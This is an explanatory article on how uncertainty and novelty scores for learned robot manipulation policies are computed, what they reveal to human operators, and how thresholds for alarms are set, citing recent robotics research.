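# Robot Uncertainty and Novelty Scores as Explanations for Human Operators

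## Robot policies, uncertainty and what operators need to know

A robot policy is the learned function that turns camera images, joint readings and often a written instruction into actions. Most policies output only actions, so a person watching gets no indication of how reliable the next movement is or whether the scene resembles the policy's training data. Researchers therefore compute additional scores while the robot runs. An uncertainty score should rise when the policy's action is less reliable, and a novelty score measures how far the current input is from the training data. A score that crosses a threshold can set off an alarm, which can bring in an operator, the person who supervises the robot on site or remotely and can take control of it. Roboticists disagree about whether such scores give the operator any explanation.

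A robot arm can fail in several ways at a household job such as picking up a cup and putting it on a shelf. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a very similar task, run in a university lobby with soup cans. The arm succeeded most of the time. When it failed, it hovered over the can, pushed its gripper into it, shoved the can into the shelf or dropped it on the table.

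### How the arm learns, and how it drifts

A person steers the arm through the task many times. Each recording pairs camera and joint readings with the actions the person made the arm take, and training adjusts a neural network until it produces similar actions from similar observations. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, stresses that the result is a mapping from situations to actions, not a recording of one movement. The policy receives new images as the arm moves, so the movement can change if somebody nudges the cup.

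Demonstrators also do the same job in different ways. Some reach for the cup from the left and some from the right, and a policy that averages the two may drive the gripper straight into the cup. Generative policies avoid this by learning a distribution over movements and drawing one from it. Two attempts from the same starting position can then differ without either being wrong, which makes it hard to treat variation as a sign of trouble.

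A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a network already trained on large collections of images and text. It follows written instructions, so the same arm can put the cup on the shelf or in the sink depending on the instruction. VLAs are attractive because of their breadth, but they are not yet as reliable as they are broad. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists lighting, the shape and position of objects, and the phrasing of the instruction among the changes that still disrupt these models.

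Many policies, including VLAs, output an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions predicted at once. Each chunk contains *h* actions. The robot carries out the first *k* without using a new image, and then the policy takes a new image and predicts the next chunk. With *h* = 30 and *k* = 10, the last 20 actions of one chunk cover time steps that the next chunk also covers.

If the gripper arrives a few millimetres to the left of where the demonstrators held it, the next image shows the cup from a slightly unfamiliar angle. The next action is then slightly worse, and the image after that is even less familiar. Ordinary statistical learning assumes that a model's predictions don't affect its later inputs, but a robot's actions change what it sees at every step. To address this problem, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction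 to No-Regret Online Learning*, developed a training method in which the expert also supplies the right actions for situations the learner itself has reached.

How fast the error grows depends on the task. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from earlier results showing that errors in continuous control can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, if each step enlarges a deviation by a tenth, one millimetre becomes about 17 millimetres after thirty steps, enough for a robot to miss the handle of a cup.

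Chunking helps, though researchers have not settled why. The 2025 analysis attributes the benefit to stability, the tendency of the controlled system to correct small deviations. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) argues instead that the main reason is that later actions in a chunk are based on an earlier image, which contains less accumulated error and so is closer to the training data. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small action errors in twelve manipulation tasks, then either replayed the rest of the chunk or let the policy predict again. He found few states in which he could be confident that the error shrank, and growth was common where he could determine the rate. Predicting again seldom turned growth into shrinkage he could be confident about. Operators should probably not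 rely on the arm to correct a small error just because it takes another image.

### New scenes

Drift takes the arm away from its training data gradually, whereas a new scene is unfamiliar from the first image. Engineers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data on which the policy was trained. For example, if every demonstration used an opaque mug, a wine glass on the table is an OOD input.

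Some kinds of novelty harm a robot policy far more than others. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), extra objects harmed a policy least, a changed background harmed it more, and a changed target object harmed it most. Tests on real robots confirmed this order. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, note that "out-of-distribution" (OOD) has no agreed definition, and they separate two ideas that the term often conflates. The first is a difference between two populations of data, such as kitchens in the training set and living rooms afterwards. The second is which inputs a particular model can be trusted to predict well. A model that recognises cookware partly by the kitchen behind it may fail on a pan on a sofa. But a model can also fail on a rare input from the population it was trained on,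 because the training set held too few examples.

Whether a situation is new to a robot is a different question from whether the robot will fail. The robot may work normally with new wallpaper behind the shelf, yet fail to grasp a familiar mug because its handle is turned to the wall. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses classifiers to detect changed inputs and sort them into seven known types, and a separate predictor to estimate the risk that the attempt fails.

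### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, give the standard division of uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which function fits the data, and collecting more data where they are sparse reduces it. Fifty demonstrations with glasses, for example, would help with the wine glass. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or overlap in the data themselves, and more of the same data does not reduce it. If the shelf has two free places and the demonstrators used either one, a thousand more demonstrations will not determine which place comes next, because the choice follows no pattern.

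Bhatt and colleagues note that a different source of data can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, as a more reliable clinical test does in medicine. The usual word for this uncertainty, "irreducible", is therefore a little too strong. If the depth camera gives noisy readings on a shiny cup, a second camera at the wrist may reduce the arm's uncertainty.

The distinction matters because the unfamiliar glass gives the operator a reason to step in, whereas the two free places are a reason to leave the arm alone.

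When an operator steps in, control passes from the robot to the person, which is called a handover. Bhatt and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in medicine, where a diagnostic system declines to answer and asks a doctor when it estimates a chance of error above 5 per cent. The system wastes the doctor's time if its estimates are too pessimistic and acts on bad predictions if they are too optimistic. The robot arm has the same trade-off, but it can't always wait for a person as the diagnostic system can, for example when a cup is slipping out of its gripper above the shelf edge. The arm therefore also needs a fallback, such as holding still, for when nobody takes over.

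### Four questions

An operator who looks up at the arm, now stationary beside the cup, may want to know any of these:

1. What will the robot do next? It might close the gripper, back away, or swing towards the operator's hand.
2. Will it succeed? The cup may or may not end up on the shelf if nobody intervenes.
3. Why is it in trouble? The glass may be unfamiliar, or somebody may have knocked the camera.
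4. What help does it need? The operator could turn the cup, wipe the lens, choose a place on the shelf or take the controls.

A signal, whether a score, a display or an explanation, is interpretable to an operator to the extent that it helps answer one of these questions. Answering one may not answer another. An operator who sees the gripper's planned path can still be wrong about whether the grasp will hold. A 30 per cent chance of success doesn't explain why the grasp is likely to fail. An operator who knows the cause is a reflection on the glass may still not know whether to dim the lamp or take over.

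For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people who had watched videos or read reports of robots at work. The questions covered the robot's next action, success and problems, the reasons for failures, and whether the robot needed help. Participants rated questions about potential problems and how the robot would handle them most important, at 4.01 out of 5. Why-questions, the main focus of explainable AI research, ranked second lowest at 3.58.

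Operators may still need to know causes. Only 26 of the 190 why-questions concerned a failure or an inability, and most of the others were about choices, such as why the robot put the eggs in the fridge. The participants were also imagining a robot at home, rather than supervising a real one with a stop button at hand and a cup about to fall.

It also helps to distinguish a robot's chance of success from the way it might fail. Sheidlower and colleagues illustrate this with a robot putting away a vase. An owner who knows the robot usually succeeds can look elsewhere, but one who is warned that it may drop the vase has a reason to stand close, ready to catch it.

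### What watching leaves open

Operators can see many failures once they have begun. In the robot experiments in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026), the operator stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. The four questions are harder to answer by watching.

Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026) observe in *LM-X* that the same gripper displacement may belong to a normal approach, a correction after a missed grasp, or an oscillation. If a gripper reaching for a cup moves two centimetres to the left, what happens next depends on which of these it is. In a normal approach, the gripper is on its way to the handle and will close shortly. In a correction, it has just brushed past the handle and is coming back for another attempt, which may well work. In an oscillation, it will keep moving right and left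 until someone stops it. A patient observer can recognise an oscillation by the third swing but not on the first, and by then the cup may already have fallen.

A robot can also keep moving smoothly after it has failed at its task, so smooth motion is weak evidence of success. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a robot that failed to grasp a black bowl and then carried its empty gripper along the normal route to the plate. Another robot, instructed to open a drawer, made a placing motion near a plate instead. From across the room or over a poor video link, an arm that moves smoothly towards the shelf without the cup looks as if it is doing its job. Agia therefore treats erratic behaviour, where successive action chunks conflict, separately from failures in which the robot moves consistently but stalls or strays and makes no further progress on the task.

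The cause of a failure is the hardest thing to determine from video. Ahmed and colleagues note that when a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or issued the closing command too early. A misjudged position might call for a better camera view, and a premature command for another attempt under the operator's control. The relevant information may still exist inside the network. Quartey points out that a policy can use information internally without exposing it in a form that another component can interpret.

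### Reliability is not a reason

A reliability score describes how much an operator can rely on an action. An explanation of a decision traces how the policy arrived at the action, for instance through parts of the image, features inside the network or particular demonstrations. An operator may need to respond differently to the same score. For example, the arm's uncertainty score might be 0.8 on Monday because the cup is an unfamiliar glass, on Tuesday because the shelf has two free places, and on Wednesday because somebody has knocked the camera. The operator should take over on Monday, do nothing on Tuesday and straighten the camera on Wednesday.

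Conversely, an operator might learn that the policy used the cup's handle to guide its movement and still not know whether the grasp will hold.

Bhatt and colleagues make a good case for counting uncertainty as a form of transparency. They define transparency as giving people relevant information about how a model works, and an account of the model's reasoning may not be enough to judge whether the model is wrong or lacks the knowledge for the task. A doctor deciding whether to override a model's diagnosis needs to know how uncertain it is, and an operator ready to take over from a robot needs the same kind of information. Lou and colleagues go further and call estimates of progress, next event and reliability "explanatory signals", partly because their policy produces these estimates while generating its actions.

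Agia separates monitoring from explanation more strictly. He argues that monitoring can prevent unsafe outcomes but does not explain why a policy behaves as it does. To explain the behavior, he estimates how each training demonstration influenced the robot's later success or failure. Ahmed and colleagues similarly object that most failure detectors reduce what they extract from the policy to a single score, so an alarm signals a failure without identifying what went wrong inside the policy.

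Much of this disagreement is about whether interpretability should serve the person's decision or uncover the policy's mechanism. Of the four questions, a bare reliability score helps the operator answer "will it succeed?" It also gives a hint that the robot may need help, but not which kind. The operator can't learn from it what the robot will do next or what is causing the trouble. The score is therefore a partial form of interpretability, but it doesn't explain the decision. Bhatt and colleagues describe uncertainty as complementary to explainability, so their view doesn't require the score to be an explanation.

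Their argument holds only if the robot is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its observed success. Otherwise the operator receives false information. In *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction*, Leusmann, Wang and colleagues (2023) separate the robot's own uncertainty from its ability to express that uncertainty and from the person's ability to understand it. They treat the robot's own uncertainty as directly measurable, as the accuracy of a prediction. This seems harder than they suggest, because Sinha and colleagues report that image classifiers are often confidently wrong on OOD data. The uncertainty score may therefore be lowest for the wine glass, where the operator most needs it to be high.

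## How uncertainty and novelty scores are computed

Uncertainty scores use the policy's output. They measure how widely its possible actions spread, or how much the actions change when engineers replace or disturb the network that produces them. Novelty scores use only the policy's input. Each method has its own scale, so 0.8 from one method can't be compared with 0.8 from another.

### Entropy of sampled action chunks

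Generative policies draw each movement from a distribution, so a computer can draw many movements for the same image and measure how much they differ. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, built a score on this idea, which they call action-chunk entropy. The computer samples a batch of action chunks, for example 32. For each future time step it collects the 32 gripper positions, lays a grid over the space they occupy and counts the positions in each cell. If a share *p* of the positions falls in a cell, the entropy of that time step is

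E = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the occupied cells. Adding up E over the time steps of the chunk gives the score. E is zero when all the positions share one cell, and it rises as they spread over more cells. With 32 samples it can reach at most 5 bits, when every position has a cell to itself.

Römer and colleagues chose entropy over variance because many tasks have several good solutions. Suppose the arm has to carry the cup past a bottle, and half the demonstrators passed 20 cm to the left of it and half 20 cm to the right. The table compares the two measures for the gripper's sideways position beside the bottle, with cells 3 cm wide.

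| Sampled movements | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All on the left, in one cell | 0 cm² | 0 bits |
| Half on the left, half on the right, one cell each | 400 cm² | 1 bit |
| Spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells, centred on the bottle | about 47 cm² | 3 bits |

Variance is by far the highest for the clean split, where both routes succeed, and much lower for the scatter, where some movements hit the bottle. Entropy is more sensibly higher for the scatter than for the clean split. But it is still higher for the clean split than for a single route, and it can be as high as for the scatter. If the movements on each side of the bottle spread evenly over four cells, the split also reaches 3 bits, although every movement clears the bottle. This uncertainty is aleatoric, as with the two free places on the shelf.

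The computation also treats each time step separately, so 32 smooth movements, half on each side, get the same entropy as 32 movements that keep jumping between the sides. It uses only the position of the gripper, so the score doesn't reflect uncertainty about when to close the fingers. The score also depends on the size of the cells, which the 2025 version fixes from earlier successful rollouts. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version for comparison, which sets the cell size to 3 per cent of the range of the current samples. This worked better in the paper's experiments, but a scatter of a few millimetres can then score as high as one of several centimetres.

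A more basic problem is that all 32 samples come from the same network. If that network has learned to close the gripper in the wrong place on a glass, it may do so in all 32 samples, and the entropy will be low. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) argues that the entropy of a single policy, by design, cannot capture epistemic uncertainty, though the two may happen to rise together. The paper tests this on ten simulated household tasks. When seven of the tasks had no demonstrations, tasks with fewer demonstrations tended to have higher entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Once every task had some demonstrations, the correlation fell to 0.21.

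The method needs no change to the policy and no second network. The policy must generate a whole batch of chunks for each prediction, although a graphics processor can do much of this in parallel. FIPER, the alarm system for which the 2025 paper developed the score, raises an alarm only when both the entropy and a novelty score are high.

### Token entropy and the averaging trap

Some VLAs don't need sampling because they output probabilities. OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters, describes each action with seven numbers: three for the gripper's change of position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. For each number, the network assigns a probability to each of 256 possible values, or tokens, before choosing one. The token entropy is −Σ p log p over those 256 probabilities. It is near zero when one value has almost all the probability and highest when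 all 256 are equally likely.

This takes almost no extra computation, because the network computes the probabilities anyway. But many recent VLAs generate continuous movements and have no such probabilities. For these models, researchers have tried the entropy of the language component's word predictions instead. This entropy had almost no relation to failure. Their rank correlation across tasks was 0.10 in the 2026 experiments of Römer and colleagues and −0.09 when Keller and colleagues repeated them.

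Token entropy gives seven numbers per time step, and a rollout has hundreds of steps. These numbers are usually averaged into one score, which can hide a short spike in uncertainty. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Averaging Trap". For example, a robot might make two attempts of 300 steps each to put a cup on a shelf. In the successful attempt, the entropy stays at 1.3 throughout. In the failed one, it stays at 1.0 except for 30 steps around a botched grasp, when it jumps to 3.0. The failed attempt averages only 1.2, so the successful one appears more uncertain.

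Tang and colleagues instead average the entropy over a short window, slide the window along the rollout and keep the highest result. With a window of 50 steps, the failed attempt in the example scores 2.2 and the successful one 1.3. They tested the method with OpenVLA on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, where chance is 0.5. On ten long tasks, averaging over the whole rollout gave an AUROC of 0.468, and the window raised it to 0.699. On tasks about spatial relations, the window raised it from 0.845 to 0.908.

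Tang and colleagues found that averaging scores over a window worked better than taking the highest single value, because successful attempts also contain brief spikes, for instance during small corrections of the grip. Windows of 50 to 90 steps worked best on the long tasks. These last about 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, roughly as long as a single reach or grasp.

They also gave more weight to the entropy at steps where the movement reversed direction, on the theory that shaking often precedes failure. This raised the AUROC on the long tasks from 0.699 to 0.738. Finally, they let an optimiser choose the window length, the weight for reversals and a weight for each of the seven action numbers, and reached 0.838. The optimiser gave the gripper the highest possible weight in all four groups of tasks, which makes sense because many things go wrong during grasping. But in two of the four groups it weighted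 steady motion 19 times as heavily as reversals, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts, so shaking is probably not a reliable sign of failure.

All these settings were tuned on rollouts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures. On a real robot, someone would have to let the arm fail repeatedly to get these labels. Settings tuned on the spatial tasks still reached 0.715 on the long ones, so a new task may not need a full new set of failures.

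### Disagreement between separately trained policies

Engineers can estimate epistemic uncertainty by training two policies on the same demonstrations, shuffled differently. The policies behave similarly where demonstrations are plentiful, because the data constrain what they learn. They may extrapolate differently to a wine glass, because the demonstrations with opaque mugs provide little information about how to handle one. A group of policies trained this way is called an ensemble, and the disagreement among them is the uncertainty score.

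The measured difference between two policies depends on how they are compared. Suppose both policies have learned to pass the bottle on each side half the time. If a computer draws one movement from each policy and measures the distance between them, half of the pairs end up on opposite sides, 40 cm apart. The average distance is 20 cm, although the policies are identical.

Velocity-field disagreement, which Römer and colleagues introduced in 2026, avoids this by comparing the policies while they generate an action. It applies to flow-matching policies, which most of the newer VLAs use. Such a policy starts from a chunk of random noise. The network looks at the image and the current state of the chunk and outputs a velocity, meaning the direction and speed in which the chunk should change. After a number of small steps, often ten, the noise has become a usable action chunk. The progress from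 noise to action is the flow time *s*, which runs from 0 to 1. For two policies, the score takes these steps:

1. Draw a chunk of random noise.
2. Give the same chunk and the same camera image to both policies, and record the velocity from each.
3. Square the length of the difference between the two velocities and multiply it by *s*/(1 − *s*).
4. Move the chunk one small step along the velocity from policy 1, and return to step 2 until the chunk is finished.
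5. Average the results over the steps and over several draws of noise.

As a formula, with *N* steps, this is

u = average over noise draws of (1/N) Σ s/(1 − s) · ‖v₁(xₛ) − v₂(xₛ)‖²

where xₛ is the unfinished chunk at flow time *s*, and v₁ and v₂ are the velocities from the two policies. The full version repeats the procedure with policy 2 in the lead and averages the two results. The factor *s*/(1 − *s*) is 0 at the start, 1 halfway and 9 at the last of ten steps, so differences count most when the action is nearly finished.

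Two policies with the same even split between left and right have the same velocity at every point, so the score is zero whichever side of the bottle the noise ends up on. If one policy always goes left and the other always goes right, the velocities differ and the score is high. Römer and colleagues also checked this on a small artificial problem in which every input had two equally likely clusters of answers, training five models on inputs from a ring-shaped region. The score was high far from the ring, where the models had no data, and closely followed the models' actual error.

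The factor comes from Römer and colleagues' proof that the weighted difference, summed over the whole flow, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For example, if two policies have learned bell curves of width 1 whose centres are a distance *d* apart, the sum is *d*²/2, so doubling the distance quadruples the score. The average divergence between pairs of policies is an approximate upper limit on the epistemic uncertainty. The proof applies to exact velocity fields, but a robot uses trained networks and ten coarse steps, so in practice the score is an approximation.

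Training a second policy costs money, and running it takes time. Most laboratories cannot afford to train a large VLA from scratch several times, so Römer and colleagues took one pretrained model and trained it further two or more times. They measured running time on SmolVLA, a small VLA with about 550 million parameters, which needed 170 milliseconds to generate a chunk. They also measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that set off an alarm and the share of successes that did not.

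| Version | Added time per chunk | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four policies | 251 ms | 0.78 |
| Two policies | 89 ms | 0.73 |
| Two policies, one flow time, one noise draw | 32 ms | 0.70 |

The version that needs the least computation seems a good choice for an arm that predicts a new chunk about once a second. Römer and colleagues also tried a Laplace approximation, which uses a single trained network to estimate what other weights would have fitted the data nearly as well. Even for the last layer alone, this took about five hours, compared with 30 minutes to train a second policy further, and the resulting score was worse.

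Across ten tasks, the disagreement was higher where the policy failed more often, with rank correlations of 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 for three different models. All six rival scores did worse. This is good evidence that the score tracks something relevant, but it may only be separating practised tasks from unpractised ones, which is enough to do well in this test. When Keller and colleagues repeated the experiment with SmolVLA, the rank correlation was 0.75 for velocity-field disagreement and 0.82 for a count of how many demonstrations each task had.

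The score misleads when both policies make the same mistake, because they still agree closely. This may happen more often than one would expect from an ensemble, since the policies start from the same pretrained model and are trained on the same demonstrations. Keller and colleagues cite earlier research which found that ensemble members often converged to similar functions. Two such policies could both reach for the rim of the wine glass as if it were a mug. Römer and colleagues add that some scenes look simple but are hard because of how objects behave on contact, and a score computed from the first image may not reflect this difficulty.

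### Variance predicted by the policy itself

A policy can also output its own uncertainty. Instead of one number for the gripper's next position, the network gives two, a mean μ and a variance σ². In the usual training method, the network minimises

(a − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ²

where *a* is what the demonstrator did. The first term punishes a small variance when the prediction is far off, and the second punishes a large variance when there is no need for one. The best choice of σ² is the average squared error on similar demonstrations. At runtime the score is available at once, with no samples and no second network, but engineers have to build it into the policy before training. Lou and colleagues likewise built the reliability estimate of *LM-X* into the policy itself.

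One limit of this approach is that a single mean and variance can't represent two separate routes. If half the demonstrations pass the bottle at −20 cm and half at +20 cm, the best-fitting mean is 0, which is straight at the bottle, and the best-fitting variance is 400 cm². The large variance correctly reflects how much the demonstrations differ, but it doesn't show that there are two good routes with a bad one between them.

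The other limit concerns new scenes. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, set out the standard division of variance. If several different networks are all plausible given the data, then

total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of the networks' means

The aleatoric part is the average of the networks' variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of their means. If two networks have both learned the even split, each has mean 0 and variance 400, so the aleatoric part is 400 and the epistemic part is 0. If one network always outputs 20 cm left and the other 20 cm right, each has variance 0, so the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is 400. The total is the same in both cases, but the robot lacks knowledge only in the second.

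A single network outputs only its own variance, which leaves out the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Training does not ensure that this variance is right for inputs outside the training data, so it might be large for the wine glass or as small as for the most familiar mug. Keller and colleagues note that such estimates can become unreliable for these inputs.

### Sensitivity to internal perturbation

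Lee and Har try to get the benefit of an ensemble from a single trained policy. They make slightly altered copies of it and measure how much the actions change. A small change to the network should have little effect if the training data firmly determine the behaviour, but otherwise the copies may choose different actions.

The alteration is a random matrix that they add to some of the network's weight matrices:

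ΔW = (σ/√d) · A Bᵀ

Here *d* is the number of inputs to the layer, σ sets the strength, and A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers. Their product is as large as the original matrix but needs far fewer random numbers. If the original is a square matrix with 2,048 rows, and A and B have a width of 64, it takes about 262,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. The computer draws these numbers once and keeps them for the whole rollout, so each copy behaves consistently over time. It then gives all the copies the same image and starting noise. The score is the variance of the predicted actions across the copies, averaged over the time steps of the chunk and the numbers that make up each action. The robot carries out only the actions of the unaltered policy.

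Because the starting noise is the same, a choice between two routes should contribute less to the score than it does when the computer samples many actions. Lee and Har's comparison with sampling supports this. They used the π0.5 policy on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with moved objects, changed surroundings or altered colours and sizes. Over twelve groups of tasks, the average AUROC was 0.866 for perturbation, 0.843 for action-chunk entropy and 0.814 for the variance of sampled actions. Perturbation beat the variance of sampled actions in all twelve groups, but action-chunk entropy beat perturbation in six.

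The method requires no training, but the policy must run several times for each prediction. One altered copy gave an AUROC of 0.852 and four gave 0.866, so most of the benefit comes with the first copy.

A weakness of the method is that the best perturbation strength varies between models and setups. Lee and Har chose 0.6 for π0.5 in simulation and 0.05 for another model. On a real arm that put cups into a box, the best value for π0.5 was 0.1, with an AUROC of 0.75. At 0.3, the AUROC fell to 0.40, which is worse than chance. They found the value for the real arm by comparing 20 successful and 10 failed attempts. The method needs no training, but an engineer would apparently still need some failed attempts to set it up on a new robot.

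It is also unclear what the score measures. Each member of an ensemble has learned from the data, whereas the altered copies are random variations of one network, and nobody has checked that they fit the demonstrations. A high score might mean that data are missing, or only that the altered part of the network is sensitive to small changes. In practice, the difference between using an ensemble and using altered copies may be small. When Römer and colleagues replaced the second policy in velocity-field disagreement with a copy whose weights they had altered with random noise, balanced accuracy fell only from 0.70 to 0.68. When they altered only the part of the network that generates actions, it reached 0.62 at most, so the part that processes images and instructions seems to matter more.

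### Random network distillation

Novelty scores can be computed with a single version of the policy. Most start from an embedding, a list of numbers that the policy's network computes from the camera images and other inputs. Similar scenes should have similar embeddings.

Random network distillation uses two extra networks. Engineers fill one of them, the target, with random weights and never train it. Its output for any given embedding is arbitrary but fixed. They train the other, the predictor, to reproduce the target's output on embeddings from successful rollouts. The score for an observation O is the remaining error

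s(O) = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖

where f is the predictor and g the target. The predictor has had practice on familiar scenes, so the error there is small. It has had no practice on a wine glass, and since the target follows no pattern that the predictor could guess, the error is usually larger.

In their 2025 experiments, Römer and colleagues gave the predictor six layers and the target four, so that a poor match would not just mean the predictor was too small. They trained the predictor on 50 successful rollouts per task in simulation and 10 on real robots. It needs no examples of failure, which is an advantage over methods that do. At runtime, the two small networks add little computation to what the policy already does.

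The random network distillation score rises for new things whether or not they matter. In a 2026 paper, Römer and colleagues put fruit or a pan in the background of a real robot's workspace, and the method raised an alarm in about 60 per cent of the attempts that went on to succeed. In Lee and Har's simulations, its AUROC ranged from 0.968 for one group of tasks to 0.542 for another, though both involved changed objects. On their real arm, however, it was the best of the five methods, with 0.948 against 0.862 for perturbation. The arm had learned one task with a green cup and was then given a black one. Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure tend to coincide in such a narrow setting.

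### Feature distance

It is also possible to measure the distance to the training data directly. One method that Lee and Har tested compresses the embeddings of successful rollouts to their main directions of variation, sorts them into clusters and stores the centre of each cluster. The score of a new embedding *e* is its distance to the nearest centre,

u(e) = minⱼ ‖Pe − cⱼ‖

where P does the compression and the cⱼ are the centres. The computer has to store only a few centres, and the comparison is very quick.

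The Mahalanobis distance divides the deviation in each direction by the usual spread in that direction, so a shift counts for more where the data normally vary little. For example, a one-unit shift is unremarkable in a feature that varies by ten units from day to day because of lighting, but remarkable in a feature that never varies by more than a tenth of a unit. Plain distance can be misleading because it counts both shifts equally.

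The AUROC for clusters ranged from 0.362 to 0.948, depending on the group of tasks. A value well below 0.5 means that the failed attempts mostly looked more familiar than the successful ones. This could happen if an arm stays close to its usual path and misses a moved object, because its observations then change little, while an arm that adapts to the move gets new ones.

### Gaussian-process kernel variance

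Keller and colleagues use a more refined measure of distance, which takes into account how the training points lie in relation to each other. It comes from Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models that treat an unknown function as random and become more certain about it near points with data. The score is

u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

Here *z* is the embedding of the current observation and Z is the set of embeddings from the training demonstrations. The kernel k measures similarity:

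k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2ℓ²))

The similarity k is 1 for two identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth ℓ. K is the table of similarities between all pairs of training embeddings, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that allows for noise. The formula starts from k(z, z), which is always 1, and subtracts the part that the training data account for.

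With a single training point, a bandwidth of 1 and λ = 0.001, the formula shrinks to

u = 1 − exp(−d²)/1.001

where *d* is the distance from the training point. At distance 0 the score is about 0.001. At distance 1 it is 0.63, and at distance 3 it is 0.9999, so the training point has practically no influence any more.

The inverse matrix accounts for redundancy between training points. If a second training point duplicates the first, the score at distance 1 stays at 0.63, because the duplicate adds almost no new information. If the second point is instead on the opposite side of the point being scored, also at distance 1 from it, the score drops to 0.35. A hundred near-identical demonstrations therefore don't produce low scores across a large region.

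The score depends heavily on the bandwidth. At distance 1 from a single training point, the score is 0.63 with a bandwidth of 1 and 0.11 with a bandwidth of 3. Neither score is a probability of failure. Keller and colleagues set the bandwidth from typical distances between the training embeddings, which is reasonable, but other choices would be too.

Before the robot starts work, the computer runs the policy once over the selected training images, stores the embeddings and factorises the matrix K + λI. Factorisation time grows with the cube of the number of training points, and memory with the square. For about 1,500 points, the factorisation took well under a second. Keller and colleagues went up to about 10,000 points, where the matrix has 100 million entries. For larger sets, they suggest approximations that scale linearly with the number of points, but they have not tested these. If engineers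 retrain the policy, they must recompute all the embeddings.

Scoring takes less time than with an ensemble. For 500 starting situations, the version that uses embeddings from the vision and language part of SmolVLA took 0.8 minutes, compared with 38.8 minutes for velocity-field disagreement. A version that uses a later stage, close to the action output, took 8.9 minutes. Both were about as good as velocity-field disagreement at ranking tasks by how often the policy failed, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.75.

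The formula doesn't include actions. The score is therefore just as low for a task that the policy never learned properly, or that the demonstrators contradicted each other on, as for a task the policy has mastered. The score measures whether the training data contain something similar to the current situation, and Keller and colleagues caution that a low score doesn't establish that the policy can act successfully there. Leaving out actions is an advantage for the bottle, because a scene with two good routes gets a low score as long as the demonstrations cover it.

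### Feature collapse

All the novelty scores described here assume that different scenes have different embeddings, but training a network to predict actions does not specifically encourage this. The network may map a new scene close to a familiar one, which is called feature collapse. For example, if every demonstration used an opaque mug, the network may respond only to a handle and a rim, and a wine glass can then get almost the same embedding as a mug.

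If the embedding of the glass lies at distance 0.1 from that of a training mug, the kernel formula gives a score of about 0.01. The images may look completely different to a person, but the embeddings have already lost that difference. Random network distillation and feature distance have the same problem when they use these embeddings. Velocity-field disagreement can also miss the difference, since both policies come from the same pretrained model and may fail to distinguish the same objects.

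Information can also get lost between the network and the score. Keller and colleagues shifted the gripper position that the robot reported by 3 cm, without moving the arm. The kernel score from the vision and language part distinguished shifted from unshifted observations no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. Velocity-field disagreement did a little better, at 0.62. The kernel score combines 2,888 numbers, only eight of which describe the robot's state, and then compresses them to 512. A separate kernel score that used only those eight numbers detected the shift every time.

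Some collapse is useful because it prevents false alarms for the operator. A policy that ignores wallpaper should give a kitchen the same embedding before and after redecoration, so the novelty score should stay low. Collapse is harmful when the network discards a difference that should change the action, such as the thin stem of the glass.

Engineers can reduce feature collapse with spectral normalisation, which constrains a network's layers during training so that the network better preserves the distances between inputs. Keller and colleagues decided against it because it would have required changing and retraining the policy, and they wanted a score that works with any trained policy. Their score therefore relies on the embeddings being good enough, which they acknowledge the training does not guarantee.

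## Turning a score into an alarm

An operator can't watch the score constantly, so the robot needs a threshold at which to raise an alarm. The right threshold depends on the task, even for the same score. Engineers usually derive it from earlier rollouts in which the same robot succeeded.

### The conformal rule

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. Römer and colleagues describe a simple form of it in their 2025 paper on FIPER:

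1. Collect *M* successful rollouts.
2. Write down the highest score in each rollout.
3. Sort these *M* maximum scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose the highest acceptable false-alarm rate δ, and take the maximum score at position ⌈(*M* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.

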